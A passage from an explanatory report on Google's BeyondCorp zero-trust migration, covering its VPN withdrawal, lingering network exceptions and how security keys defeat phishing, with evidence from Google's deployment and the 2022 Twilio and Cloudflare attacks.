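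Home printers were harder. An engineer who typed a printer's address into the browser got an error, because the extension sent the request to Google's proxy, which could not reach a printer in somebody's house. The extension could not detect the problem, since the internet connection was working. Google put the instructions on the error page, which appeared only when someone tried to reach the kind of address private networks use.

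Anyone can switch off the proxy setting this way and then reach the printer. This gives them no extra access to Google, because its internal services are still behind the proxy.

The same automatic setup made it easier to replace a laptop. Someone who borrowed one from a self-service station could be working again within minutes. A permanent replacement came with a certificate but was not yet trusted. Its owner could claim it and request a higher trust tier from a phone that Google already trusted, and the laptop received that tier once it met the requirements. In many cases the owner didn't need to speak to a technician.

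### Explaining a refusal

BeyondCorp had so many rules that it was hard to explain why a request had been refused. Escobedo and colleagues say that even an experienced engineer might need several minutes and queries to many internal systems to find the cause of one refusal. Google showed about 12 million denial pages a day, too many to investigate by hand.

Google built a portal that does the same diagnosis automatically. An employee who is denied access can click a button on the denial page to send the details of the request to the portal. The portal repeats the access check, collects current data from each system involved, finds the condition that failed, and shows the reason in plain language. For example, if the tool is open only to a certain group, the portal shows the group's name and a link to the page where the employee can ask to join. If the laptop has fallen to a lower tier, the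 portal shows the reason and how to fix the problem.

Employees can also look up all their devices before anything goes wrong, such as before a trip or a demonstration. Support technicians can search by username or device to see why access was refused and how to fix it.

A good explanation would also help an attacker, since it could tell someone with a stolen laptop exactly which group to join or which setting to change. Google therefore kept the portal separate from the access proxy, which anyone on the internet can reach. It also made the amount of detail depend on how far it trusts the person and device asking. In extreme cases the portal only tells the person to contact the support desk, where a technician verifies their identity before looking at the details. The drawback is that an honest employee may get less help if their laptop is no longer trusted.

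### Withdrawing the VPN

Most staff eventually no longer needed the VPN, but many kept their access. According to Ward and Beyer, Google's early approach was to restrict the VPN to people with a proven need, remove access from those who had stopped using it, and encourage the rest to give it up once all their tools worked through the proxy.

By 2017, Google had automated most of this. New employees had no VPN access by default, and the page for requesting it had instructions to first try the tool they wanted to use. If they requested access anyway, software tracked which services they reached through the VPN. After 45 days without using a service that required it, they received an email saying that their access would expire in another 30 days, then a reminder a week before it expired. Employees kept their access if they used even one service that BeyondCorp did not yet support.

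An unnecessary VPN account could therefore remain open for at least 75 days, a long time by security teams' standards. But employees didn't have to fill in a form to justify their access, and managers didn't have to judge their reasons. Anyone who received the email had already gone 45 days without needing the VPN.

New hires kept asking for VPN access because those who had worked elsewhere assumed that remote access required a request to the IT department. They asked before trying anything, though the designers had expected them to open a tool from home and simply find that it worked. Google added a short, non-technical explanation to its orientation for new staff and showed them the green icon. Escobedo and colleagues say this "virtually eliminated" the confusion and the support requests, but they give no numbers.

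Saltonstall called the whole migration "mostly complete" in early 2018. Google kept the VPN, however, and relied on it again when its offices closed in 2020. Gonçalves reported in 2023 that some specialised uses had yet to be moved.

### The support figures

Peck and colleagues provide the main evidence that the move went smoothly. BeyondCorp at first accounted for 0.8 percent of the issues Google's technical support handled, but by 2017 its share had fallen to 0.3 percent. They also write that BeyondCorp caused 30 percent fewer support issues than similar large changes to Google's internal technology.

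The figures suggest that the migration did not overwhelm the support desk. However, Peck and colleagues do not give the total number of issues, so BeyondCorp's share may have fallen because other problems increased. They also do not name the changes they used for comparison, or say whether those affected as many people. It is unclear how technicians decided that BeyondCorp had caused a problem. Some tickets were probably miscategorized, since Osborn and colleagues mention that employees easily confused access problems with other changes happening at the same time.

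Google's method also kept the hardest cases out of the early figures, because the simulator moved only people whose tools already worked. That was good for the staff, but the initial 0.8 percent does not show what would have happened if Google had moved everyone at once. Ward and Beyer's 2014 claim that the migration had "zero effect" on productivity is also too strong, since some people evidently did need help.

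No outsider appears to have checked any of this. The various accounts agree with one another, but Saltonstall co-wrote or supplied most of them.

More importantly, the support desk's figures count only requests for help. They leave out employees who spend twenty minutes fixing a problem through the portal or who give up on a tool. An engineer who finds a workaround has even less reason to call. Google's analysis of its network traffic revealed some unauthorized use and may have caught a few of these people, but Peck and colleagues do not say how much unauthorized use it found.

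## Who stayed outside the new system, and for how long?

Google meant its exceptions to the non-privileged network to be temporary, but Gonçalves and three co-authors reported in 2023 that the number of people with exceptions grew and that the BeyondCorp team gradually lost track of what those people needed. All four worked at Google and had little reason to exaggerate its failures, so their account is the best public evidence for testing the claim that staff kept BeyondCorp and did not bypass it.

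Nobody has published how many people stayed outside the new system. An abstract by Gonçalves and two of the co-authors refers to the "last 20%" of the migration, while the published article uses only the phrase "later stages". The 20% figure describes the migration and doesn't mean that a fifth of the staff stayed behind.

### Software that did not fit

The access proxy works best with a browser that can present a device certificate. Some outside vendors' programs connected over the web but could not easily be set up to present one. Others needed direct network access to several servers over non-web protocols. A few accepted connections only from approved network addresses, so they depended on the trust in location that Google was trying to remove. Peck and colleagues had already encountered some of these cases by 2017, including computer-aided design programs built around shared network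 drives and tools that had to contact a licence server.

Even software that otherwise worked well could lose performance if it moved large files or needed very fast responses and its traffic went through a distant proxy instead of straight to a nearby server. Google could not justify installing proxies close to every small group of users. In 2019, Gonçalves and O'Malley described two remedies: moving suitable computers closer to the users, or having the office network equipment forward only selected local traffic.

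Some of this work, such as financial operations and physical security, was critical to the business, so Google could not cut it off. An intruder might well target the people who did this work, whose laptops could still reach servers directly.

Other programs had many users but no official support inside Google. Gonçalves writes that they "accidentally worked" because the privileged network allowed so much. Nobody had decided that these programs should depend on that network, so the BeyondCorp team often had no obvious owner to ask for a fix.

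### Exceptions that staff granted themselves

Google had too many employees to approve each exception by hand, so it let full-time employees grant themselves permission to stay on the privileged network by choosing from a predefined list of tasks that were incompatible with the new system. Temporary workers and vendors had to ask through their managers. Support teams could request new categories for the list when new tasks came up.

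Exceptions gave an engineer with a deadline an official way to keep working, and gave Google a record of who had used them. But people could also choose an exception they did not need. Gonçalves later recommended that the support team for each tool control who was eligible for one.

Google also made openings in the non-privileged network itself, which engineers called "holes". These let certain traffic through whoever the user was:

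- Computers could connect directly to printers.
- Computers could use SSH directly across corporate networks, because some work needed high bandwidth.
- Computers could reach the chat servers that Google's reliability engineers use in emergencies.

An exception for one accountant exposed the servers to one more laptop. The SSH opening was wider because any laptop on the new network could use it, including a compromised one. An intruder would still have had to get past the SSH login.

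Peck and colleagues mention another temporary shortcut. For some awkward applications, the access proxy accepted requests from the non-privileged network without a device certificate, because the device had already presented one to join that network. This was a reasonable stopgap, but it meant trusting requests based on the network they came from again.

### The rules and what became of them

Google's engineers knew that exceptions tend to last and published sensible rules for limiting them. The table compares those rules with Gonçalves's later account.

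| Rule or practice | What happened |
|---|---|
| Software enforces an owner and an expiry date for each exception (Osborn and colleagues, 2016) | Network openings often had no clear executive owner, and some large groups of users had no support team |
| A service gets a temporary opening only if it has a "concrete plan" to comply (Peck and colleagues, 2017) | The openings lasted much longer than Google expected, and work on replacements was short of money |
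| Existing machines get exceptions while new ones must comply, so the group cannot grow (King and colleagues, 2018) | The group grew |
| The team keeps confirming that leaders support the project (Tishbi and colleagues, 2019) | Management support waned after the first rollout succeeded |

The comparison is imperfect. King and colleagues wrote about device security settings, so their advice did not directly govern the network exceptions. Osborn and colleagues described exceptions held by service owners, and Google may never have applied the same expiry rule to exceptions that employees granted themselves. Leaders may also have kept supporting BeyondCorp in general while losing interest in its hardest cases. Still, Gonçalves lists as a lesson learned that exceptions should "at a minimum, expire and require renewal", which suggests that Google's had not reliably done so.

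The early success probably contributed to the failure to move everyone. Once most people had moved, the remaining problems were scattered across many departments, and no single executive had the authority to finish the migration. Google also switched off the data analysis that had identified incompatible tools. The BeyondCorp team was left with broad groups of dozens to thousands of users, and knew less and less about why those users were still outside the new system.

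King and colleagues had argued in 2018 that if people renew an exception forever, "the control is not working", and its designers should change it or reconsider its purpose. By that standard, the non-privileged network was not working for these groups.

Google already had a better model for exceptions in its VPN permissions, which expired when people stopped needing them. Gonçalves recommends that exceptions expire the same way, provided that the company has the necessary network logs.

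### The VPN as a stopgap

The privileged network existed only inside Google's offices. When those offices closed in 2020, staff who depended on it could not connect to it from home. Some could control an office workstation remotely, but for others Google had no suitable hardware at short notice. Many teams turned to the ordinary VPN, which Google had been trying to retire. It was familiar, worked worldwide, and gave them the direct network access their tools required. Throughout 2020 and 2021, support teams worked with security staff to adapt the VPN's rules to their work.

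In April 2020, Google offered its approach to customers whose staff were suddenly working from home, in *Keep your teams working safely with BeyondCorp Remote Access* (Potti and Srinivas, 2020). SecurityWeek reported Google's claim that BeyondCorp had given its workforce the access it needed without a VPN. This was probably true of most employees, but it left out the people with exceptions, and the paper describing the stopgap did not appear until 2023. Google was more careful on its web page *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, where it wrote that "most Googlers" use BeyondCorp every day.

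The VPN stopgap also helped the migration. Once a group could work over the VPN, Google could remove the group's access to the privileged network, as long as its members kept using the VPN when they returned to the office. Some employees therefore used the VPN inside Google buildings to reach the company's own servers.

Gonçalves makes a good case for the VPN, although it looks like a step backwards because it still grants access based on a network connection. The VPN's rules listed the traffic that Google allowed, and each necessary flow had a known owner, so people could no longer come to depend on broad access without anyone noticing. Having the uses written down also made it far easier for Google to move each one to a narrower form of access later.

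### A VPN limited to named servers

The narrower replacement was a microsegmented VPN. Like an ordinary VPN, it connects a computer to remote servers, but it checks BeyondCorp's access rules and opens routes only to servers chosen in advance for each user. If an accountant needs a payment server and a licence server, malware on the accountant's laptop could use the VPN to attack those two servers, but not the hundreds of others it might have reached on the privileged network.

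Google's limited VPN can carry data over a session through the corporate firewall, which handles large volumes, or over a connection through the access proxy, which is more stable. It also supports equipment that cannot run extra software, such as the small computers built into machines.

A VPN-like network usually gives security staff a less detailed view of traffic, and less precise control over it, than a web proxy, which can inspect individual requests. Gonçalves warns that a company may end up trusting this new network in place of the old one. Google therefore reserved the limited VPN for tools that needed it and found other solutions for common tasks. It closed the opening for printers by moving to an outside, web-based printing service, and it moved SSH users to a dedicated BeyondCorp proxy.

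Emergency chat needed more care, because engineers may have to use it when other systems are down. Google moved the chat servers to its production infrastructure and let only trusted machines connect, through the access proxy. It also checked that the new setup would still work in the disasters it had planned for.

### Deadlines and temporary opt-outs

Better tools alone did not get people to move. Gonçalves reports that waiting for teams to update their own systems had failed, so Google assembled security engineers, reliability engineers, support specialists and program managers to work through the exceptions one group of users at a time. For each group, they found the support team or experts, learned what the users did, tested a replacement with them, and set a date for withdrawing their exceptions.

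Users received advance notice and documentation, and the change reached them gradually over several days. Anyone whose work broke could opt out without asking a technician, but the opt-out had an expiry date, and the user had to describe the failed task and, if possible, name someone who supported it. In the first exception system, people could only pick from known problems. The new opt-out collected information about unknown ones, which led the team to more experts and to what Gonçalves calls the "long tail of the long tail".

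Support teams had months of warning and could appeal for more time through a standard process that went up to the project's sponsor, and some got extensions. Large groups without a support team used the same process to find one that would take responsibility for them. Gonçalves advises that when nobody will support a task, executives should pay for that support or end the task. Small groups got less help, mostly office hours and a best-effort search for someone who understood their work.

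The paper by Peck and colleagues shows that the new network was already becoming the default in 2017. Google was still withdrawing access to the old, privileged network after the pandemic began. By June 2023, according to Gonçalves, it had moved its employees off the privileged network. Exceptions therefore lasted at least three years after the default changed, though the published accounts do not show how long any one person kept theirs.

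It is unclear whether Google has since moved the last specialised work off the ordinary VPN. In July 2026, Adkins and Ramamoorthy called the internal adoption of BeyondCorp a success without mentioning those VPN uses. Valente and Zalewski already label BeyondCorp "Legacy", but they do not mention them either.

Valente and Zalewski propose that BeyondCorp's successor grant exceptions for one action at a time. When an action looks risky, the system might ask the person to explain it, touch a security key or get a manager's approval. The exception would end with the action, so nobody would have to remember to revoke it. But people who get these requests many times a day may start to respond carelessly, and Google has not yet published results on this.

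### Exceptions, off-switches and workarounds

A person can be outside a control with official permission, by using a switch its designers provided, or by finding an unapproved way around it. These are very different evidence about whether staff accept the control, and the public record covers some better than others.

Exceptions are the best-documented way of staying outside the new system. Google recorded who held them, and its engineers have admitted that the exceptions lasted too long and became too common. No count is available, nor any figure for how many were unnecessary.

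The browser extension's "Off: Direct" setting is an off-switch that anyone can use, according to Saltonstall, and Google recommends it for hotel Wi-Fi and home printers. Another setting, "Off: System Alternative", is for people with a valid reason to run a different proxy extension. Escobedo and colleagues explain that some employees need to see how advertisements appear in other countries, so Google also added a menu of countries to its own extension. None of these settings removes the checks in front of internal services, so even frequent use would not show that staff were evading BeyondCorp.

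Workarounds are the hardest exceptions to see, though Google's engineers clearly worried about them. King and colleagues gave users grace periods partly because harsh rules drive people to look for workarounds, and Gonçalves and O'Malley gave the same reason for keeping the system reliable. Osborn and colleagues also looked for existing practices that let users get around restrictions. None of them reports how many people used workarounds. The "temporary workarounds" that Peck and colleagues encouraged technicians to write down were approved fixes, not ways of evading the rules.

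No independent study of workarounds at Google appears to exist, but surveys elsewhere suggest that it would be wrong to assume they were rare. BetaNews' *83 percent of IT and engineering professionals bypass security controls* takes its figure from a survey of 1,000 people in North America by Tailscale, which sells network access software and benefits if people think existing controls are bad. The figure also includes anyone who admits to bypassing a control, even if they don't do so regularly.

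A little outside reporting describes how Google responds when staff object to a control. In 2023, Google chose more than 2,500 employees for a trial of desktop computers without internet access. According to CNBC's *Google restricting internet access to some employees to reduce cyberattack risk*, it then opened the trial to volunteers and let some of the selected employees opt out. This control was separate from BeyondCorp, but Google again officially allowed some staff to stay out.

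A full-time employee with an incompatible tool could stay on the old network without asking anyone, which makes widespread secret evasion of BeyondCorp less likely. For the same reason, a low number of workarounds, if Google ever published one, would be weak evidence that everybody could work within the new system.

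## Why does phishing fail against a security key?

BeyondCorp's rules about who may use a service work only if the login identifies the right person, and Google protects that login with security keys.

*Security Keys*, a 2016 paper by the keys' designers, Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, assumes that attackers are skilled and that most people will type their password into a good copy of a login page. The designers therefore wanted a login that stays safe even when the copy fools the user.

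### Public-key signatures

A security key is a device that generates pairs of numbers, each consisting of a private key and a public key. The device uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check that the signature belongs to that message, but not to sign anything. The check fails if even one character of the message changes.

Users have to reveal a password to prove that they know it. A one-time passcode has the same weakness while it is valid. A signature proves that someone has the private key without revealing that key, and a thief who copies a website's whole database gets only public keys.

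### Registration and login

Suppose an engineer at a company called Acme registers a new security key:

1. Acme's server sends the browser a challenge, a long random number that it has not used before.
2. The browser writes the challenge and the address of the page into a short record called the client data. It sends the key Acme's domain and a hash of the record, which is a fixed-length fingerprint of its contents.
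3. The engineer touches the key.
4. The key creates a new key pair for Acme's domain alone. It returns the public key, a "key handle" with which it can find the private key again, a certificate from its manufacturer, and a signature.
5. The server checks the response and saves the public key and the handle in the engineer's account.

A later login goes as follows:

1. The engineer enters a username and password. The server sends a new challenge and the saved handle.
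2. The browser checks that the page may use Acme's credentials. It writes new client data and sends the key the domain, the handle and the hash.
3. The key finds the private key and checks that it belongs to that domain. If it does not, the key rejects the request.
4. The engineer touches the key, which signs the response.
5. The server checks the signature with the saved public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

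W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), a working draft of the next version of the login standard from the web's main standards body, specifies what the key signs. In the simplest case it is only 69 bytes:

*signature = Sign(private key, hash of the domain + flags + counter + hash of the client data)*

The two hashes are 32 bytes each, the counter is four bytes, and the flags, which record facts such as whether somebody touched the key, take up one byte. Because of the challenge, each signature works for only one login, so an eavesdropper who records it can't reuse it. The W3C recommends challenges of at least 16 bytes, which are far too long to guess.

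Origin binding relies on two values that the browser supplies, the domain and the page address. Neither the user nor the page's code can change them.

### One attack on two kinds of login

Suppose the engineer gets an email about an expiring password and clicks the link. It leads to a domain spelled "acrne", with an r and an n in place of the m. The page looks just like Acme's, and its connection is properly encrypted, so the browser shows no warning. The engineer types a username and password, and the attacker's server immediately enters them on Acme's real login page.

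If Acme uses one-time passcodes, its server now requests one, and the fake page does the same. The engineer reads six digits off a phone and types them in. The attacker's server forwards them to Acme's server, which logs the attacker in because the code is correct, still valid and not yet used. The code is the same whichever page the engineer types it into. NIST therefore does not count any login code that a user types by hand as resistant to phishing.

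If Acme uses security keys, its server sends the attacker a challenge and the engineer's key handle. The attacker needs the engineer's key to sign the challenge, so the fake page passes the challenge and key handle to the engineer's browser. The page must also specify which domain's credentials to use.

The fake page can ask for Acme's credential, but the browser checks the request against the address it is connected to. A page may use credentials only for its own domain or a parent of that domain, and "acme" is neither of these for a page at "acrne", so the browser stops with an error before the request reaches the key. A company can publish a list of other domains that may share its credentials, but the list has to be on the company's own site, where the attacker cannot add to it.

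The fake page can also ask for credentials for "acrne", which the browser allows because any site may ask for its own. The security key rejects the request because it created this private key for Acme. Lang and colleagues made the error identical to the one for an unknown handle, so the attacker does not learn that the handle belongs to this security key.

In both cases the attacker has no signature to forward, and the login fails. Acme's server also checks the address, in case a faulty key signs anyway. The client data would contain "acrne", so the server would refuse it. If the attacker changed "acrne" to "acme" before forwarding the data, the hash would change and the signature would no longer match. The attacker might instead persuade the engineer to register the key with the fake site, but that would only create a new key pair unknown to Acme's server.

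The engineer doesn't need to notice any of this. They may see a message that the browser can't find a suitable credential, blame the key and touch it several more times, but no touch will produce a signature that Acme accepts. NIST's definition of phishing resistance requires the protection to work "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in. The engineer has still given away a password, and the attacker can try it anywhere that doesn't require a key.

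This protection depends on the browser correctly identifying the site it is connected to, which it does using certificates that outside organisations issue to domain owners. If an attacker obtained a false certificate for Acme and also diverted the engineer's traffic, the browser would report Acme's real domain and the key would sign.

A stricter method, channel binding, prevents this by having the key also sign an identifier for the encrypted connection. A signature relayed over another connection then fails, even if the domain is right. Lang and colleagues used channel binding where the browser and server supported it. An earlier edition of NIST's guidelines required security keys to use a similar technique, Token Binding, to reach its top level. But the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that standardised the keys, pointed out that most major browser makers had since dropped it. NIST now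 accepts binding to the domain name as well, though it considers channel binding more secure. That concession seems reasonable, because the remaining attack requires much more than a lookalike page.

### How one small chip serves unlimited accounts

The security key creates a separate key pair for each account, so two websites cannot compare public keys to find out that they share a user. But a long list of private keys would soon fill the small memory of a cheap chip.

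Lang and colleagues solved this by having websites store the private keys in encrypted form. The chip scrambles the site's domain with one secret, mixes the result with the new private key, and encrypts the mixture with another secret. Both secrets exist only in that chip. The website saves the encrypted result, called the key handle, and sends it back at the next login. The chip then decrypts it, recovers the private key, and compares the domain inside with the one from the browser, which is how it stopped the request for "acrne".

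The chip therefore needs no extra memory for each new account. Someone who steals the handles from a website cannot decrypt them, and someone who finds a lost key cannot read a list of its owner's accounts from it.

### The counter and the maker's certificate

The key adds to a counter each time it signs, and the server stores the last value. Suppose somebody copies the key when the stored value is 57. The engineer then logs in three more times, bringing the count to 60. If the thief now uses the copy, it sends 58, which is lower than the stored value, so the server can detect a problem.

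If the thief logs in first, however, the server accepts 58 and gives no warning until the engineer's next login, when the genuine key also reports 58. The server cannot determine which key is the copy, and W3C treats a mismatch as a sign of cloning but not proof, since a malfunction can also cause one. Some devices have no counter and always report zero. The counter is therefore mainly useful for detecting copies, and the chip itself has to prevent them.

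The manufacturer's certificate gives the server evidence of what kind of device is being used, which is called attestation. A company can use it to accept only models it trusts, or to reject a model after someone finds a flaw. If every key had its own certificate, websites could use it to track people, so Lang and colleagues recommended that each batch share one. A website can then identify a key's batch but not the individual key. W3C also allows a form of attestation for employers that includes a serial number, so a company can check that an employee is registering a key it issued.

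Attestation does not show who is registering the key. An attacker who controls the connection during registration could register their own genuine key of the same model in place of the user's. The user's key would then fail the next time they logged in directly, which might expose the substitution. Registration therefore needs at least as much protection as later logins.

### What a touch proves

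All of the keys require somebody to be physically present. Some have a touch sensor and others a mechanical button. One early model stayed powered for only a short time, so its owner had to unplug it and plug it in again for each login. Malware on the engineer's laptop can request a signature, but it can't get one unless somebody activates the key by hand.

Touching a security key does not prove who touched it, because an ordinary touch sensor does not read fingerprints. Most Google employees received a tiny key that stays in the laptop's USB port, so a thief who takes the laptop usually gets the key too. The password is then the account's main remaining protection.

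A touch is good evidence that someone was present when the key signed, but weak evidence that they understood and agreed to a particular action, because most keys have no display. Malware could wait until the engineer expects to touch the key, then send its own request first, and the engineer couldn't tell the difference from the key. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that a clever attacker could change the amount of a bank transfer this way, although the attacker would still need a touch.

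### From second factor to passkey

The keys that Lang and colleagues describe follow the U2F (Universal Second Factor) standard, which adds a key to an existing password. Its successor, FIDO2, consists of WebAuthn, which covers communication between the website and the browser, and CTAP, which covers communication between the browser and an external key. According to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*, WebAuthn became an official web standard in March 2019. A second version followed in April 2021 and a third, the current one, in August 2026. W3C kept the signature format compatible, so servers can check signatures from old U2F keys in the same way.

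With FIDO2, the device can also check a PIN or fingerprint before it signs, and record in the signed flags that it did so. One device can then supply two kinds of proof, and the user no longer needs a password. The device never sends the PIN to the website, so someone who learns the PIN still has to steal the device. NIST requires at least four characters and allows no more than ten wrong attempts in a row, so a thief has a one in a thousand chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN.

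A PIN or fingerprint is better evidence of who is present than a touch, but two colleagues can still share a PIN or both enrol a finger on the same device.

The term "passkey" refers to login credentials of this kind. W3C uses it more strictly, for a credential that the device can find without the server supplying an identifier, so the user doesn't have to enter a username. The device or the computer has to store such a credential, so a small hardware key can hold only a limited number.

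A device-bound passkey stays on the device that created it, such as a security key or a laptop chip. A synced passkey can be copied, usually through a cloud account, to a person's other phones and computers. Both resist fake login pages because each passkey works only with the domain it was created for. Synced passkeys are more convenient when someone loses a phone, since the replacement can fetch them from the cloud.

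However, an attacker may also be able to fetch synced passkeys. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* warns that someone might break into the cloud service or abuse its account recovery process, and that some services let users share passkeys with other people. A synced passkey is therefore only as safe as the cloud account and its recovery process.

Websites can tell synced passkeys from credentials that stay on one device. When a device creates a credential, it permanently marks whether the credential can be copied, and it includes this mark in every signed response. A company can therefore refuse synced passkeys for sensitive accounts. If it also wants proof of which hardware made the mark, it needs attestation.

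### How NIST ranks the options

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current rules for US government logins, defines three levels of assurance. Many private companies also use these rules, which are part of SP 800-63-4, as a reference.

| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of proof | One | Two | Two, including a cryptographic device |
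| Phishing resistance | Not required | Must be available | Required |
| Copyable private keys | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Deliberate action, such as a touch | Not required | Recommended | Required |
| Longest session | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (required) |
| Longest idle time | No limit | 1 hour (recommended) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

A password with a one-time passcode can reach level 2, and so can a synced passkey that requires a PIN or fingerprint. A synced passkey cannot reach level 3, however well the cloud service protects it, because its private key can leave the device. NIST (2024) issued interim guidance on synced passkeys.

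A hardware key can reach level 3, the top level, with either its own PIN or a separate password. Google's original combination of a password and a touch of the key could therefore qualify, if the key had passed the government's cryptography tests and the sessions were short enough.

Level 2 includes both logins that a fake page can defeat and logins that it cannot. The FIDO Alliance objected in comments on the earlier edition, saying that the shared label misled organisations into thinking the two kinds were equally strong. Its members have an interest in the phishing-resistant kind, which they sell or use, but the relay attack on passcodes shows that the objection is sound. Temoshok and colleagues keep the shared level, but they now require every level 2 service to offer a phishing-resistant option. They also require federal agencies to make their staff, contractors and partners use one.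 A company that asks its staff only for "level 2" may still end up with passcodes.

For ordinary staff accounts, a synced passkey is a reasonable choice, especially if device management keeps it on approved devices. For privileged accounts, a device-bound hardware key with a PIN or fingerprint is better. The company should use attestation to confirm the key's model and should not accept synced passkeys for these accounts. Having a copy of an administrator's private key in a personal cloud account is a bigger problem than the inconvenience of carrying a device.

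W3C describes one way to issue such keys. The employer mails a key that already contains a device-bound passkey and sends a temporary PIN separately, so a thief who intercepts the parcel cannot use the key. Because nobody can back up the private key, each person also needs a second security key, registered in advance and stored somewhere else. Otherwise, anyone who loses their only security key has to ask the company to let them in another way.

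## What happened when organisations required security keys?

Google gave each employee one security key per computer, or about two per person. When Lang and colleagues described the rollout in 2016, more than 50,000 employees had keys. The keys were replacing one-time passcodes, so the researchers could compare login times, failed logins and support requests for the two methods within one workforce.

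### Google's deployment study

Google averaged the time each staff member took to log in during an arbitrary two-day period, counting both the password and the second factor. People with security keys logged in much faster. The paper shows the averages on a bar chart but doesn't give exact figures.

The old method was already fairly quick. KrebsOnSecurity describes it as a phone app, but Lang and colleagues, who had the login records, report that most passcodes came from a USB device that typed the code when touched. The user had to click the right box on the page, touch the device, and then press Enter or click a button. With a security key, the browser passes the signature to the page, which can submit the form itself. Most employees also received a tiny key that stayed in the USB port, so they only had to touch it. The chips that Lang and colleagues tested took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds to sign,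 so the length of a login depends mostly on what the user has to do.

In the same period, 3 percent of passcode logins failed, but no security-key logins did. Someone who logged in with a passcode ten times a week would have had about one failure every three weeks. However, the paper does not define a failure, so the zero may understate the problems employees had with keys. If an employee can't find the key and gives up, the server may not record a failure.

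*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google and New York University, looked at ordinary Google account holders who had chosen two-factor login. They completed only 67 percent of requests for a security key, compared with 75 percent of requests for a code from an app and 82 percent for a code sent by text message. When the researchers left out requests that people had skipped or abandoned, the figure for keys rose to 100 percent, so keys worked practically every time someone used one. Some of the people who didn't use their key had probably left it elsewhere, which was less likely to happen to a Google employee whose key stayed in the laptop.

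Lang and colleagues also counted support incidents from mid-2014 to late 2015. Passcodes caused more incidents than keys in every period with data, though Google collected no figures for keys while it moved its support records to a new system. The early months are weak evidence because few employees had keys then, and the paper divides each count by the total number of employees. The last months are better evidence because passcodes still caused more incidents even though the vast majority of staff had switched to keys. The last passcode users may have been unusually difficult cases, which would exaggerate the difference.

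Google's support organisation estimated that the change saved it thousands of hours a year. That is a lot of work for a support desk but little per employee. For example, 5,000 hours spread across 50,000 employees would be six minutes each a year.

The timing comparison has weaknesses. A two-day sample of logins over-represents people who log in often and have had the most practice. Lang and colleagues reply that Google asked both groups for a second factor equally often, so this should not favour either method. But they don't say that people were assigned to the groups at random, and those who switched early may have been more comfortable with new hardware. Lang and colleagues also designed the product they were evaluating. Their result is still plausible, because it is easy to check that the key removed steps from the login.

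### No "reported or confirmed" takeovers

Lang and colleagues said they could not easily measure the security benefit, since it consisted of attacks that did not succeed. In July 2018, a Google spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity that there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since the company introduced the keys. KrebsOnSecurity dated this period from early 2017, when Google made keys compulsory for a workforce that had grown to more than 85,000, so the claim covers about eighteen months.

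Because the statement covers only "reported or confirmed" takeovers, there could also have been intrusions that nobody detected or suspicious cases that investigators could not settle. It also covers only account takeovers, which are one possible result of an attack. It would not count an employee who typed a password into a fake page if the key then stopped the attacker, and it might not count malware that worked through a session an employee had already opened. KrebsOnSecurity's summary, that no employee had been "successfully phished", is therefore somewhat broader than the statement it quotes.

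Google did not say how many takeovers it had suffered before the keys, and a fall from one to zero could easily be luck. Even a count for the eighteen months before 2017 would not be a clean comparison, because most employees already had keys by the end of 2015. BeyondCorp's device checks could also have prevented some takeovers.

The statement is still some evidence, because Google is a constant target for phishing, logs its staff's logins centrally, and has a team looking for intruders. If attackers had regularly been taking over employees' accounts with fake login pages, Google would very probably have found at least one case. It is reasonable to conclude that this kind of attack became rare or stopped, but not that every employee's account stayed safe. The statement also dates from 2018, before the 2025 breach of a Google database held in Salesforce.

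### One phishing campaign, two companies

In summer 2022, a single phishing campaign reached companies with and without compulsory security keys. SecurityWeek reported that it hit more than 130 organisations. Two of them, the communications company Twilio and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, published detailed accounts.

According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), the attackers sent hundreds of text messages to current and former employees in mid-July. They posed as the IT department and said that a password had expired or a schedule had changed. The messages linked to copies of Twilio's login page, where some employees entered their credentials. The attackers used those credentials to get into internal administrative tools and reach data belonging to 209 of Twilio's more than 270,000 customers.

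The attackers also got into the accounts of 93 users of Authy, a Twilio app that generates one-time passcodes, and registered extra devices to those accounts. Twilio discovered the intrusion on 4 August and last saw the attackers on 9 August. It concluded that the same people had probably tricked an employee by phone in June.

Twilio says the wider campaign used fake pages to collect passwords and one-time passcodes, and that the attack on Twilio used similar methods. It does not specify which second factor its staff used. After the attack, it gave every employee a FIDO2 security key.

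Cloudflare already required security keys for all its applications when attackers targeted its staff. Cloudflare (2022) reports that on 20 July at least 76 employees received text messages within one minute, directing them to a fake login page. The attackers had registered the site's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to have spotted it. The page relayed each password to the attackers immediately and then asked for a one-time passcode.

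Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords. Cloudflare found in its logs that the attackers then tried to log in with the correct passwords but could not get past the security key check. This is stronger evidence than a record of no known takeovers, because the attack is known to have succeeded three times up to the security key check.

Cloudflare also responded quickly. Employees began reporting the messages within about a minute, and within three minutes the security team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the fake site. That probably kept more people from entering their passwords, but it doesn't explain why the three stolen passwords failed, because the attackers tried them on the real login page. Without the keys, the response might well have come too late, since the attackers needed only seconds to forward a code and Cloudflare didn't finish resetting the stolen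 passwords until 47 minutes after the first reports.

This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because the companies differ in size, internal tools and monitoring, and Twilio's staff may have received many more messages. Cloudflare also sells security products and recommends them in its account. But Cloudflare found evidence on the attackers' server that they were targeting Twilio too, so the two companies almost certainly faced the same attackers using much the same method. For this kind of attack, the security key is the most likely reason for the different outcomes.

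The fake page would also have offered anyone who completed the login form a program that lets an outsider control the computer, and a security key would not have blocked its installation. Nobody at Cloudflare got that far, and the company says its other software would have blocked it.

Cloudflare also says that, "like Google", it has seen no successful phishing attacks since it introduced keys. In a marketing case study, Cloudflare (2022) makes a similar claim, that it has had no successful account takeovers. These statements have the same limits as Google's, and Cloudflare's comparison is not new evidence about Google.

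### Google's study of account hijacking

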